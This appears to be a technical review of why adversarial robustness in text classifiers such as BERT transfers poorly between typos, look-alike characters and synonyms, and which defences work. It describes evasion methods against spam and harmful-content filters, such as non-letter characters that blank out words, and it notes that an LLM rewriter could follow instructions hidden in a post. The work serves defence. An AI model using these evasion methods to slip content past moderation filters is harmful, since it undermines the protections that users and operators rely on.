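|---|---|---|
| Coverage: training ignores texts outside its own perturbation set | Adding the missing kind of edit to training gives protection at little cost | The gap in the objective follows from its definition, and training curves on text fit the prediction |
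| Tokenization: different edits break the same word into different tokens | Robustness transfers better on models that read characters | Researchers have measured the different splits but not their effect on transfer |
| Attack marks: the classifier learns the traces an attack leaves instead of reading through the damage | Changing the traces removes the protection, even if the damage is the same | Models learn such traces easily, but it is conjecture that this stops transfer |
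| Conflict: features that resist one attack are weak against another | Training on both kinds of edit does worse than training separately on each | Proved for simple numerical data and measured on images, but not proved for text |

### Coverage

The training objective covers only one set of perturbations, so a classifier can reach the lowest possible training loss and still misclassify strings outside that set.

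A hypothetical spam filter shows how this happens. It gives each message a spelling score s and a vocabulary score t. An ordinary message scores 0 on both, and a spam message scores 4 on both. Character edits can lower only s, and synonyms only t, each by up to 5. The filter is linear: it compares a weighted sum of the scores with a threshold. Training places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest messages on either side.

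| Training messages | Rule for spam | Spam after character edits (s = −1, t = 4) | Spam after synonyms (s = 4, t = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | s + t > 4 | 3, missed | 3, missed |
| Unaltered and character-edited | t > 2 | 4, caught | −1, missed |
| Unaltered and both kinds of edit | s + t > 1.5 | 3, caught | 3, caught |

All three rules classify the unaltered messages correctly. Training on character edits makes the filter ignore spelling, so those edits can no longer push a message across the decision boundary. Synonyms still can, because they lower the one score that the filter still uses. The last rule resists both attacks, but training on character edits alone does not favor it.

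Training curves for BERT fit this explanation. As Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained it on single-character edits, its accuracy under those edits rose steadily, but its accuracy under word substitutions did not improve.

*Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020) notes that image researchers call this kind of failure overfitting to the training perturbation. The term would apply equally to a classifier that had learned to recognize the traces an attack leaves, so it does not identify the cause.

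### Tokenization

Two different edits to the same word can give the model entirely different tokens. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) gives three examples for "development", which is normally a single token.

| Edit | Result | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | "develpoment" | "de", "vel", "p", "oment" |
| Deletion | "develoment" | "de", "vel", "oment" |
| Insertion | "develfopment" | "dev", "elf", "op", "ment" |

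The swap and the deletion share three pieces, so training on one might help with the other. The insertion shares no pieces with either. A look-alike letter adds a character from another alphabet, and an inserted space splits one word into two. A synonym such as "growth" usually reaches the model as a familiar token, so training on synonyms doesn't teach the classifier to recognise a word from fragments.

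The number of tokens seems to matter less than which tokens they are. *Tokenization Falling Short* (2024) found that reordering errors lengthened token sequences only slightly more than other typing errors did. *TokSuite* (2025) reports that tokenizers which keep words whole tend to be more vulnerable to typos than tokenizers with smaller units, but this does not show how well training on one kind of typo protects against another.

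Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, suggest a related explanation based on character encoding. They trained BERT to detect spam text messages and then added altered spam to its training data. They trained one version on only two kinds of edit, inserted characters and invisible characters, and another on all nine kinds in the study. The table gives the share of altered spam each version caught.

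| Attack | No altered training texts | Two kinds of edit | All nine kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra spacing | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% |
| Deleted characters | 95.2% | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| Swapped characters | 95.9% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Look-alike characters | 41.3% | 79.7% | 99.5% |

Salman and colleagues conclude that robustness transfers almost perfectly between similar character edits but much less well to look-alikes, which replace Latin letters with characters from other scripts. The figures support this only weakly. BERT already caught at least 94% of the spam with the first three edits, leaving little room for improvement. Training on two kinds of edit raised the look-alike score by 38 points, two-thirds of the gain from training on all nine. For extra spacing, training on two kinds produced only half the gain from training on all nine. The researchers also did not test whether encoding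 caused the remaining gap.

Transfer also fails on models without a subword tokenizer, so tokenization cannot be the whole explanation. Belinkov and Bisk's translation model takes characters as input, yet training it on swapped letters barely helped it with fully scrambled words. Tao and colleagues also found that word edits displaced the model's representation further than comparable character edits, even though word edits produce familiar tokens.

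### Attack marks

An attack leaves traces, such as a Cyrillic letter in an English word. A classifier can learn to respond to these traces without identifying the original word.

This is most likely when the traces predict the label, as they did in the spam study. Salman and colleagues altered only spam messages for training, so strange characters became a sign of spam. After training on all nine kinds of edit, BERT caught 97.9% of unaltered spam and an even higher share of altered spam under eight of the nine attacks. We would expect this if BERT treated the traces as evidence of spam, but the test set contained only a few hundred messages, so chance could explain some of these small differences. Testing BERT on legitimate messages with the same edits would show whether it mistakes them for spam.

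A defender can avoid this problem by altering texts in every category at the same rate. The traces then carry no information about the label, although the classifier might still learn a separate way of handling texts that contain them.

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations*, measured how easily models learn to detect alterations to text. They randomly gave each text one of two labels and altered only texts with one of those labels, so the alteration was the only useful clue to the label. They tested eight alterations, including keyboard typos, look-alike letters, and digits in place of letters ("qui3t"). BERT and three other models learned to detect each alteration when every text with the chosen label was altered. They then altered smaller shares of the texts, down to 0.1%, to see how much evidence each model needed.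 On film reviews, digits and look-alike letters were the easiest to learn on average, and changes to spacing were the hardest.

The researchers also trained the models normally, with real labels. When the training data didn't include an alteration, the models lost more accuracy on it if it was easier for them to detect. The rank correlation between detectability and robustness was between −0.64 and −0.82 on the three datasets. Adding easily detected alterations to the training data also brought larger gains, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Training may therefore look most effective against the attacks that are easiest to detect.

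Zhang and colleagues say they have not established a causal link between detectability and robustness. They also did not train on one alteration and test on another, so their results do not show that learning an alteration's traces prevents transfer. Tokenization could also explain the correlations, because an edit that breaks up many tokens may be both easy to detect and harmful. The researchers suggest that digits and look-alikes are easy to learn probably because they strongly affect tokenization.

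### Conflict between perturbation sets

The spam filter above could resist both attacks if it trained on both. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that this is sometimes impossible. In their example, each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and d + 1 numbers that give clues to it:

$$x_0=\begin{cases}y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal{N}(y\eta,1)$$

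The first number is a strong clue to the label if p is high. Each of the others comes from a normal distribution with mean yη and variance 1, where η is very small, so each is a weak clue, but together they are a strong one. If d is 10,000 and η is 0.02, for example, their sum averages 200 for positive inputs and −200 for negative ones, with a standard deviation of 100. The sign of the sum then gives the correct label about 97.7% of the time.

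One attacker can change every number by up to 2η, which is 0.04 here. This can move the average sum for positive inputs from 200 to −200 but hardly affects x₀. The other attacker can make changes totaling at most 2, which is enough to flip x₀ from +1 to −1 but can change the sum by only 2. A classifier that relies on x₀ therefore resists the first attack but not the second, while one that relies on the sum resists only the second.

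Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier can have an average error below 50% across the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same label. This is because the attacks can make positive and negative inputs look the same. Lowering every weak clue of a positive input by 2η leaves x₀ positive but makes the weak clues negative on average. Flipping x₀ on a negative input gives the same distribution, so any classifier that is right about one of these altered inputs is wrong about the other. They prove a similar result for small noise combined with rotations and shifts of an image.

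A milder conflict arises if each attack on the invented filter can lower its score by 8 instead of 5. The altered spam messages then lie at (−4, 4) and (4, −4), with the ordinary message halfway between them at (0, 0). No linear rule can catch both without also flagging the ordinary message, but a filter that flags a message when either score is above 2 can. An attacker who uses half of each attack lowers both scores by 4, which gives the spam the same scores as the ordinary message, so no rule can tell them apart. Tramèr and Boneh likewise found that, in some versions of their model, only a non-linear classifier could resist both attacks separately, and no classifier could resist mixtures of them.

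Tramèr and Boneh also measured conflict on CIFAR10 photographs. A network trained on small changes to every pixel kept 71.0% accuracy under that attack, and one trained on changes with a limited total size kept 66.2% under its own. Without conflict, a single network could reach up to 66.2% against an attacker who chose the more harmful attack for each image. The best network trained on both attacks reached 61.1%. It classified all its training images correctly, so the conflict appeared only on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the network may have memorised training images because it could not learn features that resisted both attacks.

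In their experiments with photographs, rotation left black areas at the edges, so a network could have detected rotated images and classified them differently. Training did not produce the best average accuracy that this strategy would have given. Networks evidently do not always use the marks an attack leaves, even obvious ones.

The proofs concern numerical inputs and do not carry over directly to text. In the example above, altered inputs from different categories become indistinguishable. This cannot happen in text if every edit preserves the label a human reader would give, because the same string would then need two labels. Some classifier could then resist both attacks, since a human reader does. Any conflict between robustness to the two attacks would have to come from the features the model uses, its size or its training data.

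Measurements on text give mixed evidence about whether robustness to one perturbation conflicts with robustness to another. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained BERT on word substitutions from TextGrad, its accuracy on character-edited reviews rose for about the first 400 steps and then fell, while its accuracy under word substitutions kept improving. A conflict would produce this pattern, but the loss of accuracy on unaltered reviews could also explain the fall. Belinkov and Bisk found that training on full scrambles made keyboard typos more harmful to their French translator, yet a translator trained on both came within 0.7 BLEU of the best score for each. The harm from training on scrambles alone therefore came mostly from the lack of typos in the training data, with very little sign of a lasting conflict.

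### When robustness should transfer

Transfer is guaranteed in one case. If every text's test set A(x) lies inside the set B(x) used in training, the worst loss over A cannot exceed the worst loss over B:

$$A(x)\subseteq B(x)\quad\Rightarrow\quad \max_{x'\in A(x)}L(\theta,x',y)\ \le\ \max_{x'\in B(x)}L(\theta,x',y)$$

If B(x) contains A(x), a classifier that labels every string in B(x) correctly also labels every string in A(x) correctly. For example, robustness to all strings within two edits includes robustness to single swaps, which have an edit distance of 2, but robustness to one edit does not. The guarantee holds only if the classifier labels every string in the larger set correctly, which training with an approximate search or random noise rarely achieves.

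In principle, a large enough edit budget would also cover synonyms. But changing "great" to "good" takes four edits, while changing "good" to "bad" takes only three, so a budget that allows the first change also allows the second. Training on "bad" with the original label would teach the classifier to ignore the meaning of the review.

The containment rule correctly predicts the asymmetry between scrambles and swaps. Belinkov and Bisk swapped neighbouring inner letters, so every swap is a possible inner scramble, and every inner scramble is a possible full scramble. A word of eight different letters has 5 such swaps, 720 arrangements of its inner letters and 40,320 arrangements of all its letters. Training on a larger set protected against the smaller ones, but the only smaller set that protected against a larger one was swaps, which protected against inner scrambles. Inner scrambles of short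 words are often single swaps.

Containment alone does not explain why the training worked so well. A random scramble of an eight-letter word produces one of its five inner swaps about once in 8,064 attempts, and Belinkov and Bisk scrambled the training texts only once, so the model must have handled many swaps it had never seen.

The model's weights suggest why training on full scrambles might help with swaps, which change only the order of letters, but not with keyboard typos, which change the letters themselves. Each of the model's filters examines six characters at a time. After training on full scrambles, the weights within each filter were nearly equal across the six positions, so the filters responded mainly to which letters were present and much less to their order. Training on typos left the weights much more varied.

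Belinkov and Bisk also built a translation model that averages the embeddings of a word's letters, which makes it insensitive to their order. Trained without noise, it scored 34.26 BLEU on both unaltered and scrambled French text but only 4.27 on text with keyboard typos.

Robustness may therefore also transfer when two attacks damage the same features, even if neither set contains the other. This is a conjecture, supported by the weights of one kind of translation model. It would also explain why Formento and colleagues' training method protected BERT against synonyms from several sources. Tamber and colleagues found that training reward models on passages with inserted content also helped the models resist swaps and other small edits, although the two kinds of attack produce different texts. Training on HotFlip edits or embedding noise did not reliably help against inserted content. The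 inserted content may have affected features that the smaller edits also exploited, but the researchers did not identify those features.

Cohen and colleagues argue more broadly that training on embedding noise should protect against edits it never included. They base this on a two-dimensional plot of sentence embeddings, in which many altered sentences fell inside ellipses drawn around the unaltered ones. But sentences that look close in two dimensions may be far apart in the hundreds of dimensions the plot leaves out, and embedding noise cannot split a token, as a character edit can.

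### An experiment to separate the explanations

An experiment could use two kinds of edit, such as character swaps and look-alike letters, for which robustness to one transfers poorly to the other. The researcher would first set the edit budgets so that both attacks fool an ordinary classifier equally often, since a stronger test attack could otherwise look like failed transfer. The researcher would then train a separate classifier on each kind of edit and test both classifiers by trying every permitted edit on short texts.

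To isolate the effect of tokenization, the experiment needs texts with unusual tokens but no typos. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) describes a suitable control. The typo "youneg" becomes two tokens, while "young" is normally one, so the study also splits "young" into two. This separates the effect of the typo from that of the extra token.

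The researcher could then make four changes, one at a time.

| Change | Result to look for | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Train one classifier on both kinds of edit | It matches both of the separately trained classifiers | Coverage |
| Train one classifier on both, then repeat with more data and a larger model | It still falls short of the separately trained classifiers | Conflict |
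| Train on correctly spelled words split into unusual tokens | It resists swaps and look-alikes that it has never seen | Tokenization |
| Add look-alike letters after the end of an otherwise unaltered text | Its answers change more often than before adversarial fine-tuning | Attack marks |

Repeating the original comparison on a model that reads characters would be a second test of tokenization. If robustness transferred no better on that model, and training on both kinds of edit protected against both, coverage alone would be enough to explain why robustness didn't transfer between those two edits.

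## Covering several kinds of attack at once

A defender who expects typos, look-alike letters and synonyms can train the classifier on all of them, repair each text before classifying it, or change the classifier so that small edits affect it less.

### Average and worst-case training

Suppose that a defender has m attacks, and that A_i(x) contains every text that attack i can make from x. Training on the average gives each attack equal weight:

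$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ \max_{x'\in A_i(x)}L(\theta,x',y)\right]$$

Worst-case training counts only the attack that does the most damage to each text:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{i}\ \max_{x'\in A_i(x)}L(\theta,x',y)\right]$$

The half-and-half model in the translation study and SDBN's split batches are both closer to averaging, because every kind of example adds to the loss, not just the most harmful kind.

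The two objectives can favour different classifiers. In this invented example, two classifiers label the same two reviews as positive or negative. The table gives their losses.

| | Review 1, typos | Review 1, synonyms | Review 2, typos | Review 2, synonyms | Average loss | Average of the worst losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.525 | 1.00 |
| Classifier B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

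With two categories, a loss above 0.69 means a wrong answer. Averaging favours classifier A, because the low losses on its very confident correct answers offset the high losses on its errors. But an attacker who tries both typos and synonyms fools it on both reviews. Worst-case training favours classifier B, which assigns only 55% probability to its answers but gets all four right.

A "worst-case" test score can also hide this difference. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines worst-case performance as the score under whichever attack does the most damage across the whole test set. Classifier A would score 50% on that measure, since each attack fools it on one review. It would score zero against an attacker who chooses the best attack for each review.

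Worst-case training can waste effort on an attack that no classifier could resist. If some synonyms change a text's meaning, the loss on them may stay at 2.0 whatever the classifier learns. Cutting the loss on typos from 1.5 to 0.1 would then lower the average loss but leave the worst-case loss unchanged. The defender therefore has to check first that the labels stay correct under every attack. Worst-case training also requires more searches, because finding the worst attack on a text means running all m of them, while a defender can estimate the average by drawing one attack at random for each text. Where the perturbation sets conflict, neither objective will produce a classifier that matches those trained on each attack separately.

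### Separate adapters for each known attack

If a new attack appears, a defender who trained one classifier on a pool of attacks has to train it again on the whole pool. Nguyen and Le (2024), in *Adapters Mixup*, propose a method called AdpMixup that avoids this. It leaves the pretrained model unchanged and trains small added layers, called adapters. One adapter learns from unaltered text, and each of the others learns from examples of one known attack. For every new text, AdpMixup blends the adapters' weights:

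$$\theta=\theta_0+\beta\,\Delta_{\text{clean}}+(1-\beta)\,\Delta_{\text{adv}}$$

Here θ₀ stands for the pretrained parameters and each Δ for an adapter's weights. The value of β depends on how uncertain the model is about the text, measured by the entropy H of its predicted probabilities. With the clean adapter, altered texts tend to give higher entropy than unaltered ones. AdpMixup therefore compares H with the highest and lowest values on 100 unaltered training texts:

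$$\alpha=\frac{H_{\max}-H}{H_{\max}-H_{\min}}$$

It makes a similar estimate from the uncertainty of the adversarial adapter, and β is the mean of the two estimates.

In an invented example, entropy on the unaltered texts ranges from 0.02 to 0.62. The clean adapter gives a new text probabilities of 80% and 20%, so H is 0.50 and α is 0.20. If the estimate from the adversarial adapter is 0.30, β is 0.25, and the blend is 25% clean adapter and 75% adversarial adapter. With several known attacks, AdpMixup makes one blend per attack and averages them. If a second attack gives β = 0.65, the final weights are 45% for the clean adapter, 37.5% for the first attack's adapter and 17.5% for the second's.

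Nguyen and Le tested BERT and RoBERTa on five classification tasks with four word-level attacks and two character-level ones, DeepWordBug and TextBugger. The table gives RoBERTa's average accuracy when the training and test attacks were the same.

| Training | Unaltered text (word-level training) | Word-level attacks | Unaltered text (character-level training) | Character-level attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
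| Unaltered text only | 91.7% | 49.7% | 91.7% | 59.3% |
| Adversarial examples only | 55.7% | 69.8% | 53.1% | 78.7% |
| Both, in one model | 89.8% | 65.6% | 89.2% | 71.6% |
| Equal mix of adapters | 90.6% | 66.7% | 90.4% | 72.9% |
| AdpMixup | 91.6% | 71.4% | 91.8% | 76.6% |

AdpMixup was 5 to 6 points more accurate under attack than ordinary adversarial training, with almost no loss on unaltered text. It also helped against unknown attacks. With adapters trained on character-level examples, RoBERTa's average accuracy under word-level attacks was 62%, up from 50% without adversarial training. Word-level adapters raised accuracy under character-level attacks from 59% to 65%. (TextBugger also replaces whole words, which may explain some of this transfer.)

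The next table shows how RoBERTa performed on word-level attacks left out of training as the number of known word-level attacks grew. Each cell gives accuracy on unaltered text, then accuracy under attack.

| Known attacks | One model on pooled examples | Equal mix of adapters | AdpMixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 89.9% / 60.4% | 90.6% / 64.7% | 91.6% / 65.7% |
| Two | 90.2% / 61.4% | 87.3% / 62.1% | 89.6% / 68.0% |
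| Three | 86.1% / 64.0% | 76.4% / 59.8% | 91.6% / 69.1% |

Pooling more attacks improved robustness, but with three attacks it also reduced accuracy on ordinary text. An equal mix of adapters got worse on both measures, so choosing the weights for each text seems to matter.

These scores may overstate how well AdpMixup resists a live attacker. The model trained only on adversarial examples was more accurate on attacked text than on unaltered text. On long film reviews, for example, it scored 76.9% under TextFooler and 51.1% without an attack. An attack run afresh on a model can only turn its correct answers into errors, so the tests probably used saved examples made on another model. The near-chance score on unaltered reviews also suggests label leaking, where the model learns to infer the label from the attack's edits.

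The mixing rule may also have a weakness. Attacks such as TextBugger stop as soon as the label changes, when the classifier is often still uncertain. An attacker who kept editing until the classifier was confidently wrong would lower the entropy, and AdpMixup would then rely more on the clean adapter, which is easier to fool.

Covering a new attack requires only one new adapter, but predictions take longer because the model has to assess every adapter. Nguyen and Le reduced this delay by using all the adapters only when the clean adapter gave a text a low weight. The system then used them all for at most about 30% of texts, but it missed a quarter of the adversarial examples, and overall accuracy fell from 88.3% to 85.6%.

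### Rewriting the text and combining detectors

ARHOCD, Chai and colleagues' system for detecting harmful content, works without identifying which attack produced a text. A language model, LLaMA, first rewrites the text several times in ways meant to preserve its meaning. Five classifiers then score the original and every rewrite, making 55 predictions if there are ten rewrites. The system averages these scores using learned weights. Learning starts from the assumption that a classifier is less reliable if its scores vary widely between rewrites, and that a rewrite is less reliable if the classifiers disagree on it.

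The researchers tested parts of the system on tweets that may contain rumours. The table gives success rates for attacks on characters, words, sentences and several levels at once.

| Detector | Characters (DeepWordBug) | Words (TFAdjusted) | Sentences (TREPAT) | Several levels (ExplainDrive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56.9% | 58.3% | 43.6% | 75.0% |
| BERT with adversarial training | 50.6% | 48.7% | 39.7% | 63.4% |
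| BERT with rewriting | 16.0% | 16.4% | 23.3% | 31.9% |
| Five classifiers with rewriting | 12.1% | 15.2% | 15.0% | 19.7% |

Rewriting protected BERT against all four attacks much better than adversarial training did. The full system combines the two methods. After training on the first three attacks, it had an attack success rate of 13.2% under ExplainDrive, which it had not seen before, compared with 15.1% for the best rival. The rivals also combined five classifiers, and most used several versions of each text. Without adversarial training, the system's accuracy under ExplainDrive fell from 82.9% to 79.3%, so most of its protection came from its other components.

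Chai and colleagues also derive a lower limit on the chance of a correct answer from one classifier with N rewrites:

$$P(\text{correct})\ \ge\ 1-\frac{\sigma^2}{(N+1)\,\delta^2}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and δ is the distance between their mean and the decision threshold. If σ is 0.3, δ is 0.2 and N is 10, the limit is about 80%. But the formula assumes that errors on different rewrites are independent, and rewrites of one text by one language model probably share many errors. If the correlation between their scores were 0.5, the same calculation would not give any guarantee.

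The comparison with rival methods used the same saved test set for all of them, so a live attacker who could query the whole system might do better. The rewriting step also gives attackers a new target, because the language model might refuse to rewrite a hateful post, soften it until it looks harmless, or follow an instruction hidden in it.

### Correcting typos and encoding words

Pruthi and colleagues' 2019 typo corrector is a separate network that runs before the classifier. It represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered collection of the letters in between, so "school" and "shcool" have the same representation. It then uses the surrounding words to predict the intended word. One corrector can serve several classifiers, but a wrong correction may remove a word that a classifier needs.

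*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) tested this approach against an attacker who could make one edit in every word, as long as the first and last letters stayed in place. The attack lowered BERT's average accuracy on six tasks from 86.2% to 6.6%. Training on random typos raised accuracy under attack to 12.2%, and placing the corrector in front of BERT raised it to 35.3%.

Their own method sorts the 100,000 most common English words into clusters and replaces every word with the most frequent member of its cluster, without trying to recover the original word. It assigns a typo to the cluster of the most frequent word that could have produced it. For example, "aut" could be a typo of "at" or "aunt". If those words share a cluster, the classifier receives the same input whichever one the writer meant.

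Large clusters make the input more stable but remove more information. If all words were in one cluster, no typo could change the input, but the classifier would learn nothing from the text. The method therefore merges clusters to increase a weighted sum:

$$\Phi=\gamma\,\text{Fid}+(1-\gamma)\,\text{Stab}$$

Stab rises when the typos of common words fall into fewer clusters, and Fid rises when common words stay apart. Jones and colleagues set γ to 0.3, which gave the best robust accuracy on a validation set of film reviews.

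The encoding makes it possible to check every permitted typo. "The movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 altered versions under the rules, but for most texts, the altered versions produce fewer than nine different encodings. For 66% of film-review sentences, they all produce the same encoding. The researchers could therefore run BERT on each encoding and calculate the model's exact robust accuracy, which averaged 71.3%. Training takes no longer than ordinary fine-tuning because it requires no search for adversarial examples, but average accuracy on unaltered text was 76.1%, a loss of 10.1 points.

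In 2024, Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested this defence against the Charmer attack, with BERT on film reviews and up to ten edits per text. They began with the same five rules they had used against the typo corrector, then dropped one rule at a time.

| Rule dropped | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.96% |
| Skip words of fewer than four letters | 0.96% |
| Edit each word only once | 5.46% |
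| Keep the last letter | 71.72% |
| Keep the first letter | 88.93% |
| Use only lower-case English letters | 98.09% |
| All five | 100% |

The clusters cover only typos made with lower-case English letters, which probably explains the results in the last two rows. "Terr!ble" is not a permitted typo of any word, so the defence replaces it with a blank. An attacker can use this to hide any important word from the classifier while keeping it readable to people.

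The guarantee was correct for the typos it covered, but it did not cover exclamation marks, which real attackers can use. Anyone assessing such a defence should therefore list every rule the test attacker followed, then repeat the test without each rule that a real attacker could break. Adding the missing characters to the clusters would protect against this attack, but more words would then share typos, which would probably reduce accuracy on ordinary text further.

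Abad Rocamora and colleagues consider adversarial training a more promising defence. Their results do not compare the two defences fairly, because the BERT model trained with Charmer faced only one edit per text.

### Character- and byte-level models

A model that takes characters as input does not split a misspelt word into unfamiliar pieces. A byte-level model takes as input the bytes, or numbers, that computers use to store text. In the common encoding UTF-8, replacing one English letter with another changes one byte, while replacing the Latin "a" with the Cyrillic "а" turns one byte into two.

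Neither design guarantees robustness. Reading characters helped CANINE against random noise but did not protect the HotFlip news classifier from a deliberate attack, so a defender who switches to either design still has to train the model on harmful edits. Inputs also become longer: "robustness" is two tokens for BERT but ten characters or bytes. The computation for comparing every position with every other grows with the square of the length, so this word would need 100 comparisons instead of 4.

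### Tuning with prompts

*Model-tuning Via Prompts* (2023) keeps the subword model but changes how it produces a label. Ordinary fine-tuning adds a randomly initialized layer that learns to map the model's representation of a text to a category. Prompt-based tuning instead adds a phrase such as "It was ___" to a review and trains the model to fill the blank with a word that stands for the right category, such as "great" or "terrible". This requires no new layer and resembles pretraining, in which BERT learned to fill in missing words.

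The paper proposes prompt-based tuning as a way to make fine-tuned models more robust even without adversarial examples. It takes little extra computation, and a defender can combine it with adversarial training. But it does not repair broken tokens or limit how far an edit can move the model's scores, so it does not guarantee robustness. The defender has to test the tuned model with the same attacks as any other classifier.

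### Certified bounds on edit distance

The robustness certificates for convolutional networks on AG-News came from LipsLev, the 2025 method by Abad Rocamora and colleagues. They depend on G, the limit on how much one character edit can change the margin between category y and a rival r. LipsLev finds G by multiplying a limit for each part of the network:

$$G=\lVert w_y-w_r\rVert\cdot M(K_1)\cdots M(K_l)\cdot M(E)$$

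M(E) is the most that one edit can change the sequence of character embeddings. Each M(K) is the most that a layer can magnify a change, and the first factor is the corresponding limit for the final scores. Suppose a network has two layers with limits of 1.1 and 0.9, an embedding limit of 0.8, and a factor of 1 for the final scores. G is the product of these numbers, 0.792. If the correct category leads by 1.7, the classifier is safe against two edits, because 1.7/0.792 is about 2.1.

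LipsLev runs the classifier only once per text and was at least 10,000 times as fast as earlier methods in the experiments. It also covers insertions and deletions, which interval bounds cannot handle because they require a text of fixed length. Its main difficulty is with deep models, because errors in the limits for each layer multiply. If the limit for each of 12 layers were 1.5 times too high, G would be about 130 times too high, and the method could certify almost nothing. That would be a serious problem for a model such as BERT, whose design LipsLev does not yet cover.

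Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, certify RoBERTa by a different route. Their method deletes each word of a text with a fixed probability p, between 80% and 95%, and classifies what remains. It repeats this 1,000 times to choose the most common label, then another 4,000 times to calculate how many edits the label can withstand. If μ₁ is a cautious estimate of the winning label's share and μ₂ of the runner-up's, the number of edits is

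$$r=\left\lfloor \log_{p}\left(1-\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{2}\right)\right\rfloor$$

The formula works because a changed word has no effect when the method deletes it. With p = 0.9, the chance of deleting all five changed words is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the edits can affect at most 41% of the samples. In the worst case, the winner loses 41 points and the runner-up gains 41, so changing five words cannot overturn a lead of more than 82 points. If the shares are 95% and 5%, the lead is 90 points, and the formula gives r = 5.

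CERT-ED counts edits in whole words, so one certificate covers both typos and synonym swaps. Changing any number of characters inside a word counts as one edit, as long as no space is added. Splitting "terrible" into "ter rible" counts as two edits, a replacement and an insertion. A certificate for two edits therefore covers every possible change to a single character.

| Dataset | RoBERTa's accuracy | Accuracy with CERT-ED | Median number of certified word edits |
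|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 |
| Long film reviews | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 |
| Spam email | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 |
| Satirical news | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 |

CERT-ED lost the most accuracy on film reviews, where deleting one word such as "not" can reverse the meaning. Its certificates guarantee only that the label stays the same, not that it is correct, and they hold with 95% confidence, whereas LipsLev's are certain. CERT-ED also needs 5,000 runs per text, which is a lot of computation for a busy spam filter. Word-level attacks on long texts often change more than eight words.

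### Choosing a defence

| Expected attacks | Available compute | Tolerable accuracy loss on unaltered text | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible and look-alike characters | Very little | Almost none | Clean the text first, then test with characters the cleaning program does not list |
| Typos, with little labelled data | Slightly more than ordinary fine-tuning | Almost none | SDBN-h |
| Lower-case typos inside words, with no other edits possible | Ordinary fine-tuning | About 10 points | Robust encodings |
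| Deliberate character edits of many kinds | A search for every training batch | Up to about 5 points | Adversarial fine-tuning with LEAF or Charmer |
| Several known attacks, equally likely | One search per training text, with the attack drawn at random | About 2 to 6 points | Average training on a mixture |
| An attacker who tries every known attack on each text | Every search on every training text | Unclear in advance | Worst-case training, after checking the labels |
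| Known attacks, with new ones appearing regularly | One new adapter per attack and slower predictions | Up to about 4 points | AdpMixup, after rerunning the attacks on the whole system |
| Harmful posts reworded in unpredictable ways | A language model and five classifiers for every text | Unclear in advance | Rewriting and combining detectors, as in ARHOCD |
| Changes to a few words, where the label must stay the same | About 5,000 classifier runs per text | 0.2 to 5.2 points | CERT-ED |
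| One or two character edits, where the proof must be certain | One classifier run per text | Probably large, since a small convolutional network replaces BERT | LipsLev |
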